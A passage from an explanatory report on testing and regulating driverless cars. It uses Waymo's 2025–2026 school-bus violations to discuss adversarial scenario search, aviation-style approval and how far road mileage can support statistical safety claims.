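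At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an incident in Austin one morning in January 2026. The car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

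### Whether a search would have found it

A search over known hazards would probably have found the fault in the August release. Every American driver learns the school-bus rule, so any sensible list of hazards would include it, and the failure did not require an unusual disturbance. Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in a hundred. An engineer would need three million miles of random driving for a 95% chance of seeing this happen, but only 300 randomly sampled encounters with school buses in simulation. An adversarial search over the bus's position, the direction of approach and the other traffic might need fewer runs.

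Comparing software releases would have made the search more sensitive. The earlier version did not show this behaviour, so an engineer could have run both versions through the same encounters and looked for cases where only the new one drove on. Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in this way.

To find this fault, a search needs a specification that forbids the car to move while the stop arm is out. A search that counted only collisions as failures would have passed every one of these incidents, and might have given the car a good score for keeping its distance from the children while it broke the law. The simulator also has to run the complete software, because the fault arose between two parts of that software. Waymo's recall report does not describe the tests that the August release had passed, so outsiders cannot tell which of these conditions was missing.

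The incident in Austin would have been harder to find, because the remote assistant's mistake caused it. A search could have found it only if the engineers had treated the assistant's answers as a disturbance. One wrong answer would then have been enough to produce the violation, and the engineers could have asked whether a single "No" should overrule what the car's sensors detect. The stress tests of ACAS X had the same limitation, because their simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advisories.

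Search is less informative about another Waymo case. In January 2026, a car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school (NHTSA, 2026). The child had minor injuries. An adversary can make any car hit a pedestrian, so the useful criterion is the one in Tseng and colleagues' specification, which is whether a person would have done better, for example by driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time.

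### What regulators accept

In aviation, the numerical limits apply to the design, and manufacturers do not have to demonstrate them in flight. They analyze the equipment to support the claim that it meets the limits, and they follow prescribed practice for the software.

For collision avoidance, the authorities accept a comparison, measured by the risk ratio. Searches for rare failures supplement this measure but do not replace it. Katz and colleagues describe how a committee of regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions agrees on a performance standard, which for ACAS X includes the program code. Other groups often evaluate the system independently before the committee approves it. The FAA and its European counterpart then tell manufacturers how to build compliant equipment. They also check the equipment's installation on each type of aircraft and set training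 rules.

American regulation of driverless cars relies more on oversight after the cars enter service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve the driving software in advance. The agency requires crash reports, investigates suspected defects and can press for a recall. The school-bus violations show the weakness of relying on crash reports, since no crash occurred and the agency opened its investigation because of a news story.

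International standards for automated driving cover both kinds of evidence. ISO 34502, from 2022, provides a framework for evaluating safety through test scenarios. For crash records there is the RAVE checklist, a set of best practices for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers, which according to Waymo is on its way to becoming an international standard. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, that scenario tests need a firmer basis in statistics. Passing a thousand scenarios does not by itself imply any failure rate. To get one, an engineer has to add up, over all situations,

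how often the situation occurs per mile × the probability of failure in that situation.

Scenario tests and searches can supply the second factor, but the first has to be measured on the road. The sum omits any situation that nobody listed, however dangerous, so the result needs checking against the operating record.

That record also goes out of date quickly. Waymo's faulty August release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that the release caused fewer than about one death per six million miles, a limit some 15 times the human rate. A regulator who wants a tighter limit has to assume that a new version is about as safe as its predecessors, and this release was not, at least around school buses. Simulated scenarios avoid this problem because a developer can rerun them all on every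 new version before it reaches the road.
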